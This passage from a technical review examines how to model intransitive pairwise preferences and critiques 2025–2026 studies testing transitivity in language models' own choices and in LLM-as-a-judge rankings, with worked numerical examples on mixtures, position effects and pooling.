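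This partial order leaves pairs with conflicting evidence unranked, so it may not identify a best item. It also tends to become less informative as the list grows, since each new item can reveal conflicting evidence about a pair that was ranked before. With a limited number of replies, noise will create some conflicts and hide others.

Karnysheva and colleagues avoid unranked pairs by merging items into groups. They draw an arrow from x to y whenever the language model rates x at least as good as y. If a path of arrows leads from one item to another and back, the two belong to the same group and count as tied. The groups then have an order. This removes cycles without assigning scores, but a chain of ties between close items can merge items that are far apart, such as the five answers from the judge with a threshold. Karnysheva and colleagues' other method gives one point for a win and half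 a point for a tie, and would rank the same five answers in order from A5 to A1.

**Fit several rankings.** Chawla and colleagues use a mixture in which the language model first draws one of several sets of scores and then chooses according to that set. If set k has weight w(k), the probability is

P(x,y) = Σ w(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × e^θₖ(x) / (e^θₖ(x) + e^θₖ(y)) ].

The number α(k) is the probability of choosing at random. Chawla and colleagues include it because language models sometimes refuse to choose or state that they are picking at random. As with Jim's adviser, the combined choices can form a cycle.

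At least two different mixtures reproduce the shares in the worked example (P(a,b) = 0.5, P(a,c) = 0.9 and P(b,c) = 0.6), so the shares don't determine the mixture.

| Ranking, best first | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 10% | 20% |
| a, c, b | 40% | 30% |
| b, a, c | 40% | 40% |
| b, c, a | 10% | 0% |
| c, b, a | 0% | 10% |

Item c is never the favourite in the first mixture, but it is the favourite 10% of the time in the second. More replies to the same three questions couldn't show which mixture is right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that researchers can't identify the distribution of preferences in a group of human annotators from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more responses.

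Fang and colleagues report that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is almost always identifiable if there are at least five items and the researcher knows the choice probabilities for every pair. In tests on simulated data, Chawla and colleagues' procedure recovered up to four sets of scores well but did worse with five. A mixture also doesn't give a single ranking of the language model's preferences. Combining the sets of scores into one ranking would require a voting rule, and majority voting could produce a cycle again.

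*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which allows cycles. The model gives each pair of items a number s(x,y) instead of subtracting one item's score from the other's. This number changes sign when the items trade places, and the model turns it into a probability.

A version with two numbers per item, p and q, shows how this can work:

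s(x,y) = p(x)q(y) − q(x)p(y).

If q is 1 for every item, s(x,y) is p(x) − p(y), which is Bradley–Terry. But if we place three items at equal distances around a circle, with coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), then s is 0.87 for each step around the circle. With the logistic function, the first item beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 70% of the time.

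A researcher can also keep the scores and measure the cyclic part separately. Combinatorial Hodge theory provides a way to do this, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) applies it to the Bradley–Terry model. In the worked example, the least-squares scores of 1.60 for a, 1.00 for b and 0 for c leave an error of 0.60 on every pair. The errors form a cycle that favours b over a, a over c and c over b. Adding this cycle to the score differences reproduces the observed log-odds exactly. For example, the log-odds of a over b are 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

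With three items, a model with two score differences and one cyclic parameter can fit any three shares exactly, so an exact fit is not evidence that the cycle is real. With 50 items, the model has 49 score differences and 1,176 cyclic parameters, so the researcher needs much more data or further restrictions on which cycles can occur.

If there is a strong cycle, the researcher also has no best item to report. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions one response, which Munos and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback. It treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick an item and try to win the comparison. With the three items on the circle, the best strategy is to pick each a third of the time, because then no item beats the player's choice more than half of the time. The researcher gets a probability of picking each item instead of a ranking.

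## Tests of transitivity in language models' own choices

A researcher needs a mixture of rankings or a cyclic term only if language models' choices really depart from a single ranking. The studies that have tested this seem to disagree. In one, the largest models almost never produce a cycle, while in another, 24 of 60 sets of moral choices contain at least one. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define a failure of transitivity differently.

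### Cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes (triads) at random and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and it was below 1% for the largest models. A model that picked at random from every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triads, so the largest models don't answer at random.

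But a low cycle rate doesn't show that the ranking is fine-grained. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five classes of 100. It always prefers an outcome from a better class, and chooses at random between outcomes in the same class. Three outcomes can then form a cycle only if all three are in one class. That is true of 3.9% of triads, and a quarter of those produce a cycle, so the overall rate is 0.98%. This model's cycle rate would match that of the largest models in the study, although it chooses at random in a fifth of all pairs.

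The rate of cycles also depends on which outcomes are on the list. An asteroid strike, a gift of $10 and a gift of $500,000 are easy to rank, and a list with more triads like this will produce fewer cycles. A list of 500 similar jobs would be a harder test of transitivity.

Cycle counts also can't test substitutability, because forced choices record no ties. A choice rate of 51% counts the same as one of 99%, so a model can have no cycles and still violate moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues also check how well the fitted utilities predict held-out choices, and accuracy rises with scale. But they convert the choice rates to winners before computing accuracy, so this check doesn't distinguish 51% from 99% either.

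### Gambles that were designed to produce cycles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave language models the kind of gambles that Tversky had used on Harvard students. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, five of them base models, which only continue text, and five fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions. There were five sets of five gambles, and six formats that showed the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes with or without a dollar sign. Each model saw every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which makes 20 replies per pair and 60,000 in total. (One of the ten seeds in the published list appears twice, so two of the ten runs were probably identical.)

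The researchers compared each of two transitive models, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. For each comparison they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the replies are under one model than under the other. They counted a violation if the replies were at least 3.16 times as probable under the unrestricted model as under the transitive one.

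Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from fine-tuned models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the replies more variable.

The base models may also have passed because they largely ignored the gambles. A language model that always picks "Gamble 1" splits every pair 10–10 when the two orders are pooled, and even splits fit a mixture of rankings perfectly. According to Song and colleagues, only 5% of all possible choice probabilities for five gambles fit a mixture. Because the mixture is so restrictive, the Bayes factor can favour it by a factor of up to 20 when it fits. A language model that ignored the gambles would get close to this maximum, while its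 result for weak stochastic transitivity would be inconclusive. The base models' results consistently favoured the mixture, which would be expected whether they had transitive preferences or hardly any preferences.

### A single ranking with common noise

Chawla and colleagues used a more sensitive test on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks call for judgement: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. The other two tasks have correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

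The test concerns strong stochastic transitivity and has four steps.

1. Order the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For each triad x, y, z in this order, calculate how far P(x,z) falls short of the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). If it doesn't fall short, the deficit is zero. Average the deficits over all triads.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's choice probability from the difference between the two average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
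4. Simulate 1,000 sets of replies from the curve and calculate the average deficit in each. If the real deficit is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, noise around a single ranking doesn't explain it.

The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

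Some of the deficits are small. When the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order, the median excess over the simulated deficit ranged from 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine). An excess of 0.0002 means that P(x,z) falls short by 0.02 percentage points more than noise would explain, which would hardly affect any ranking, whereas an excess of 0.092 is a gap of about nine points.

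Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices "under *any* i.i.d. noise model", in which the noise in each item's score is independent and has the same distribution. They also write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* doesn't have to, because its variances differ between outcomes. The test therefore doesn't reject that model, although Chawla and colleagues list it among their targets.

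In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 14B seems unsure how large Denver is. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but the model sometimes treats it as the third largest on the list and more often as the 41st. The strong condition fails in 13.8% of triads that include Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. A single ranking in which Denver has a much larger variance than the other cities would produce a similar pattern.

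The researchers would have to test moderate stochastic transitivity, which every model with separate variances satisfies, to reject those models as well. The second statistic in their table instead measures whether odds multiply along a chain of items, as Bradley–Terry requires. Cycles like the one with the athlete are evidence against separate variances, but 50 items form 19,600 triads, and noise alone will make some of them cyclic.

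### What the controls leave open

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each wording and order to check whether the violations came from mixing different prompts. The excess of violations remained in all eight conditions for every model and task. But fixing the order ties a position effect to particular items instead of removing it, because in one condition the item earlier on the researchers' list is always shown first.

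A position effect can then produce a cycle even if the model has one consistent ranking. Suppose the list is parrot, kayak, horse, and the model follows a Bradley–Terry formula with scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The item shown first in the prompt gets 1 added to its score.

| Choice | Earlier item on the list first | Later item first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
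| Kayak over parrot | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Horse over parrot | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

With the earlier item first, the kayak beats the horse, the parrot beats the kayak, and the horse beats the parrot, which forms a cycle that does not appear with the later item first. The average over both orders depends only on the difference between the scores, so it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and gives the correct ranking.

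The test on all the replies together balances the two orders but mixes the wordings, while the tests on separate conditions fix the wording but leave the position effect in place. A model could fail both kinds of test without having an intransitive preference if its ranking changed slightly with each wording and it favored one position. Testing each wording separately, with the two orders averaged, would rule this out.

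The labels raise a similar problem. Each item appears under a random letter, which is meant to prevent a preference for "A" from affecting the results. But the published algorithm draws the two letters only once per pair, before it goes through the wordings and orders. If a model is more likely to choose some letters than others, the resulting bias differs between pairs and stays the same throughout each condition, which would create violations that more sampling could not remove. Chawla and colleagues mention the possibility of repeating the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

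### Whether pooling creates the mixtures

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. The table gives the effective number of rankings for each model and task. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks the four fits for which the computation didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
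|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In eight of the 28 cases, the fit uses a single ranking. These cases also had excess violations in the transitivity test, and the excess for OLMo on half-lives (0.077) was among the largest in the study. A mixture with one component can't explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity, so they must have another cause.

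The mixtures do predict choices with some success. The researchers left out all replies for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choice rates. The mixtures usually did at least as well as Bradley–Terry, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is good evidence that the choices contain structure beyond one Bradley–Terry score per item. Random letter preferences, for example, couldn't help predict pairs that the mixtures weren't fitted to.

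The gain was small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits that are close to a single ranking, but that is inconsistent with their own table, where five of the seven models have more than one effective ranking for jokes and four have more than two for cities. The procedure can evidently find several rankings even when they don't improve predictions. The comparison also omits a Thurstone model with separate variances, which would be the natural alternative in cases like Denver.

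Even real predictive gains don't show that a model switches between rankings when it answers the same prompt. Half of the wordings for the jokes task give the model the role of a professional comedian. If a model ranks the jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the pooled replies are an even mixture of two rankings, even though the model always uses the same ranking for a given prompt. The day of the week likewise determined which ranking Jim's adviser used, but here the researcher chooses the wording that determines the ranking.

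The separate tests for each wording and order don't settle this, because they show that some violations persist within a condition, but not that the mixture's components persist there too. The mixture model has no term for wording or order, though Chawla and colleagues suggest that a more flexible model could account for the effect of order. A researcher could check by fitting a separate mixture to the data from each wording, or by comparing the five-ranking mixture with a model that has one ranking per wording.

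Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives only one reply, which may come from any of the rankings. But if each ranking corresponds to a different wording, a user who always phrases the question the same way will always get replies from the same ranking.

### Exact tests on moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided pooling at first. They took seven moral principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity) from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on. For each principle they chose six violations, each described in one sentence, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats (physical care) or a man not letting his wife leave home (liberty). The descriptions form six blocks of decreasing severity, with one violation of each principle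 per block. A model had to say which of two violations in a block was morally worse.

The study covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer, rather than sampling replies. Five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 sets of choices, each with 21 pairs and 35 triads.

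Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set. A set fits one ranking if, for every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked violation with probability at least 1/2. It fits one ranking decisively if this probability is always at least 0.9. It fits a mixture if some combination of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities. The last column of the table shows the number of cyclic triads they list for the sets that failed the first test.

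| Model | One ranking | Decisively | Mixture | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 420 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 of 420 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

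Wasson and colleagues conclude that most sets have a weak or unstable order, although only 1.9% of the triads are cyclic, which is close to the rate of under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models. The results look different because a set fails if even one of its 35 triads is cyclic. If each triad had an independent 1.9% chance of being cyclic, about half of the sets would fail, and 40% did. By the same standard, a model with cycles in 1% of triads would fail on a list of 500 outcomes, because it would have more than 200,000 cyclic triads.

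Fifteen of the 24 failing sets have a single cyclic triad, so reversing one of the 21 verdicts in each set would produce a perfect ranking. The test has no tolerance for near misses, so a probability of 0.499 where the ranking requires 0.5 counts as much as one of 0.01. The table of results lists the cyclic triads but does not show how far they are from passing.

Some of the single cycles are probably real. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both fail in both orders on the same three violations: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy insults a woman's looks, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. Neither random noise nor a position effect is likely to produce the same cycle four times.

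The mixture test is even stricter when a model is almost certain of its choices. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z with a probability of 0.999, and x over z with a probability of 0.99. The triangle inequality requires P(x,z) to be at least 0.998, so no mixture of rankings fits, even though the model almost always follows the ranking x, y, z. This can explain why at least three of the eight sets that fit one ranking decisively, including the only one from Llama 4, fail the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues allow a small tolerance, but only for rounding errors in the computation, and the manuscript has a placeholder where the size of the tolerance should be.

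Bradley–Terry, the Thurstone model with separate variances and the mixtures of Chawla and colleagues all produce choice probabilities that some mixture of rankings could produce. The 47 sets that fail the mixture test therefore contradict all of these models, if an exact fit is required. That is a good reason not to take the failures as evidence against any one model until someone has measured their size.

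### Order that appears in the average

Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the list of cyclic triads, in 26 of 30 cases. In Gemini's fifth block, physical care moved from first place to last, and the new ranking was the reverse of the old one except for one neighbouring pair.

Such a reversal suggests that position matters more than content. If researchers order each pair by a fixed list, a model that always answers "1" will rank the violations in the order of the list, and in the opposite order if they swap the positions. Both rankings are transitive and pass all three tests, although the model hasn't compared anything. A test in a single order can therefore pass a model that has no consistent ranking. It can also fail a model that has one, like the model that chooses between the parrot, the kayak and the horse.

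Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do, and tested the averages. The averages for four of the five models fitted both one ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. None of Gemini's 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact, meaning that the average has an order that the separate choices lack.

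The change in the mixture test has a mathematical explanation. If several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, so does their average, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. Averaging can therefore turn failures into passes but never the reverse. When choices point in opposite directions, as Gemini's do, averaging also pulls the probabilities toward 1/2, where the mixture test is easiest to pass. For example, if all three probabilities in a triad lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the triangle inequality always holds.

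For a single ranking, averaging can work either way. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking x, y, z |
| Set 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking y, z, x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

This happens in practice with Llama 4. None of its separate sets has more than five cyclic triads, but the average of those sets has 11 out of 35, more than coin flips would produce on average.

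Wasson and colleagues write that the average rankings match none of the rankings from individual blocks, but in their tables GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. For DeepSeek and Grok, the average differs from one block's ranking only in the order of two adjacent items. The averages are still misleading as descriptions of most blocks.

The average is also taken over both the two orders and the six blocks, which has two different effects. Averaging over the orders removes a constant position effect, which can reveal an underlying ranking. Averaging over the blocks combines different items, since the physical-care violation is trapping cats in one block and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler in another. A model may reasonably rank the first above an insult and the second below it, so the averaged ranking of principles may describe none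 of the model's choices. Averaging the orders within each block and testing the resulting 30 sets would separate the two effects. This test would be an intermediate step between the study's two analyses.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies use different models and items, so their results would vary even with identical methods. But the methods differ too.

| Study | Source of the choice rates | Replies pooled | What counts as a failure |
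|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Sampled replies | Both orders | No pass mark, only a rate of cycles |
| Song and colleagues | Sampled replies | Both orders, each format separate | Replies 3.16 times more probable without the restriction |
| Chawla and colleagues | Sampled replies, after reasoning in some models | Four wordings and both orders, then each condition alone | Larger deficit than in simulated data |
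| Wasson and colleagues | First-token probabilities | None, then all 12 sets | Any deviation in any triad or pair |

Sampled replies are noisy. If a model's true probability of choosing x over y is 0.52, it will still choose y more often in about a third of samples of 20 replies. Researchers who sample therefore have to allow for small violations of transitivity, and may miss some real ones. First-token probabilities don't have this problem, so Wasson and colleagues can apply an exact rule. But the first token comes before any reasoning, and they note that models can reach different conclusions if they elaborate first. They also couldn't test Claude, because Anthropic doesn't provide its first-token probabilities.

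The two studies' conclusions about mixtures are compatible for a similar reason. Chawla and colleagues favour a mixture if it predicts held-out choices better than Bradley–Terry does, which it can do without being exactly right. Wasson and colleagues reject a mixture if even one of its probabilities is off by more than a rounding error. If a language model's choices were nearly, but not exactly, a mixture of two rankings, Chawla and colleagues would favour the mixture and Wasson and colleagues would reject it.

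### Consistent choices that don't work as incentives

If a model passed every test of transitivity, its ranking would predict its choices between two outcomes, but might not affect anything else it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and outcomes from four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies.

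The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and area. The checks for transitivity also passed. Like the cycle counts, this accuracy is compatible with a fairly coarse ranking. If the held-out pairs are a random sample, a model that sorts outcomes into about nine equal classes and chooses at random between outcomes in the same class would be equally predictable.

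In the study's writing competition, texts written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time against texts written for a low-ranked one (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). This could easily be chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable effect. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not raise the win rate. Texts written to save 1,000 lives were no better than texts written for a competition with no stated reward.

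The models could write better texts, and the judges could recognize them. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the text beat the ordinary one 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Texts by models told they were "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" won 61.2% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't make the preferred outcomes any more effective.

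When winning would lead the sponsor to fund a harmful cause, the models wrote worse texts, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, not because of each model's own scores. Having each model rank the harmful causes along with the other outcomes could show whether the drop in quality follows the fitted utilities at the bottom of the scale or reflects a trained aversion that the utilities don't measure.

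## Tests of transitivity when a model judges AI outputs

When a language model acts as a judge, it compares answers that different chatbots wrote to the same instruction. Researchers collect its verdicts on hundreds of instructions and pool them to rank the chatbots. A cycle can occur in the verdicts on a single instruction or only in the pooled results.

### What pooling can create and hide

Suppose a judge ranks the answers of chatbots A, B and C to three instructions.

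| Instruction | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | A | B | C |
| Prove a theorem | B | C | A |
| Write a program | C | A | B |

The verdicts on each instruction are transitive, but pooling them produces the same cycle as with Jim's adviser. A beats B on two instructions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The judge may still have ranked every answer correctly, since the chatbots have different strengths.

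Pooling can also hide cycles. If the judge's verdicts form a cycle among three chatbots on one instruction and the reverse cycle on another, each wins half its comparisons and the pooled result is a three-way tie.

Substitutability can fail even if no cycle occurs at either level. Suppose A writes the best answer to half of the instructions and the worst to the other half, while B is always slightly better than C. A perfect judge would then find that A splits evenly with both B and C, but that B beats C every time. B would score 100% and A 50% with C as the baseline, but B and C would tie with A as the baseline.

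### Cycles and ties on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined both levels on AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers used 20 chatbots' answers to the benchmark's 805 instructions. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. They ran each comparison twice in each order, recorded the probability the judge assigned to each answer's label, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

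Their first measure is the share of instructions for which the verdicts on three chatbots violate transitivity, either through a cycle or through one of the two forms of violation that contain ties. The table also gives the rates without the tie range.

| Chatbots, strongest first | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Without tie range | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Without tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (two large gaps) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
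| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (large gap, then small) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (small gap, then large) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (two small gaps) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the violations depend on the tie range, which can produce a violation even if the judge fits Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose three answers have scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0. Each beats the next 52% of the time, and the first beats the third 54% of the time. The tie range includes 52% but not 54%, so the first answer counts as tied with the second, and the second with the third, but the first counts as beating the third.

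The second measure uses the probabilities directly. For each pair, Xu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, then calculate how far the actual preference is from the prediction. The average distance over the three pairs is zero for the scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it rose from 0.112 for the chatbots with two large gaps to 0.143 for those with two small gaps. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 for all four sets of chatbots.

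GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge, even though it had violations on fewer than 2% of instructions without the tie range. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Averaging the two orders put many of its preferences close to 1/2, so the tie range produced many violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that without the range, the verdicts were decided by other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which would never produce a cycle if the judge always followed it.

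### How much position explains

For the three closest chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both answer orders on 217 instructions, and its verdicts violated transitivity on only one of them. They violated it on 67 of the other 588 instructions. Xu and colleagues conclude that position effects contribute to the violations but aren't the only cause, because the judge's criteria can also be intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are similar in quality. For these three chatbots and the standard prompt, the evidence for this second cause is a single instruction. Position is also most likely to change a verdict when two answers are close, so the comparison doesn't fully separate position effects from near-indifference.

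Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order. The number of instructions with consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but violations of transitivity more than doubled, from 68 to 153. This may be because a judge is almost certain of its verdict after writing out an argument, so if it argues for opposite verdicts in the two orders, the average falls in the tie range. That can't fully explain the increase, because violations counted without the tie range also doubled, from 23 to 47.

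### Baselines and tournaments

Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the pooled results for the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 chatbots. When they used one randomly chosen reply per comparison instead of averaging four, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

The rankings still depended on the baseline. Using each chatbot as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only four chatbots had the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Since the pooled results contain no cycle, the disagreement must come from failures of substitutability, a property that rankings against a single baseline rely on. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, but scored 0.72 and 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus.

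Some of these failures may be noise. If the results were independent wins and losses, the difference between 0.72 and 0.68 would have a standard error of about 0.023, so it could be due to chance. Counting exact positions also makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because swapping two neighbours changes two positions. Any real dependence on the baseline could come from the judge's preferences or from the chatbots' uneven strengths.

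Xu and colleagues propose comparing every chatbot with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. When every pair is compared equally often, this gives the same ranking as each chatbot's average result against the other 19, so no single opponent has much influence.

They then compared the rankings with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The table shows how many of the 190 chatbot pairs each method puts in the opposite order to the human ranking. These counts are calculated from the published Kendall correlations. The length correction adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

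| | Fixed baseline | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 35 | 30 |
| With length correction | 17 | 13 |

With the length correction, the tournament also raised the Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, from 95.0% to 96.4%. But it requires 190 pairings of chatbots instead of 19, and over 600,000 calls to the judge at four calls per comparison. Some of the improvement may come from having ten times as much data.

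Their alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), needs fewer comparisons than a full round-robin tournament. It adds chatbots to the ranking one at a time. The researcher compares each new chatbot with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the closest-scoring chatbot it hasn't yet faced, refitting the scores after each pairing. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of chatbots already ranked. Ranking 20 chatbots takes 65 pairings, and adding one to a list of 1,000 takes 10. In trials without the length correction, SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament did. But because SWIM mostly pairs chatbots with similar scores, its results can differ from those of a round-robin if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

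### Violation rates and chance

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models as judges on questions that call for answers of several sentences. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

Some sets of three answers were "not testable". If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, comparing A with C tests transitivity. But if the judge prefers B to both A and C, or both of them to B, either result of that comparison is consistent with a ranking.

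Jahan and colleagues don't say whether their percentages include these untestable cases, which affects the chance rate. A judge that flips a coin for each pair produces cycles in 25% of all triples but 50% of testable ones, because only half of its triples are testable. Gemini's 15.3% is about three fifths of the first rate and less than a third of the second.

The three judges matched human preferences about equally well, with accuracies of 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.4% for Llama 4 and 68.3% for Gemini. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) based on nine features of the answers, such as completeness and coherence, is perfectly transitive because it in effect gives each answer a score. It was still no more accurate than Gemini, at 68.3%.

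Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied judges of people rather than of AI outputs. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The researchers measured consistency with a coefficient from 1940:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of three-item cycles and T_max is the largest number possible for a list of that length. The coefficient ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which corresponds to cycles in about 5.2% to 1.8% of triples.

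Cycles didn't necessarily make the final ranking unstable. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest consistency on three of the four datasets, but its rankings were the most reproducible on all four. If a judge repeats the same cycle in every run, the ranking can still stay the same.

### Are cycles among close items real?

Pokharel and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' finding that transitivity violations are more common among items of similar quality. Their own simulation of a Bradley–Terry judge shows the same pattern. The simulated items are equally spaced in quality, so a longer list covers a wider range and a smaller share of its triples are close in quality. This lowers the cycle rate.

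With the real language models, the cycle rate stayed roughly constant across list lengths. Pokharel and colleagues infer that the models' errors, unlike errors under Bradley–Terry, don't depend on how far apart two items are in the ranking. This doesn't follow, because they varied list length by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool. The expected cycle rate in a random subset is the same as in the whole pool for any judge, including a Bradley–Terry one.

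A higher cycle rate among close items doesn't show that a judge has intransitive preferences. If its three choices are independent, the probability of a cycle is

P(x,y)P(y,z)P(z,x) + P(y,x)P(z,y)P(x,z).

For three equally good answers, this gives the coin-flip rate of 25%. The table shows the result for a Bradley–Terry judge with equally spaced scores.

| Each answer beats the next | Best beats worst | Expected cycle rate |
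|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 55% | 60% | 24.3% |
| 62% | 73% | 20.8% |
| 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

A judge with a single transitive ranking can still produce many cycles when the answers are close. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate of 2.86% for the closest chatbots could arise if the three answers were equally good on about 11% of instructions, GPT-4-Turbo chose between them at random, and no other instruction produced a cycle.

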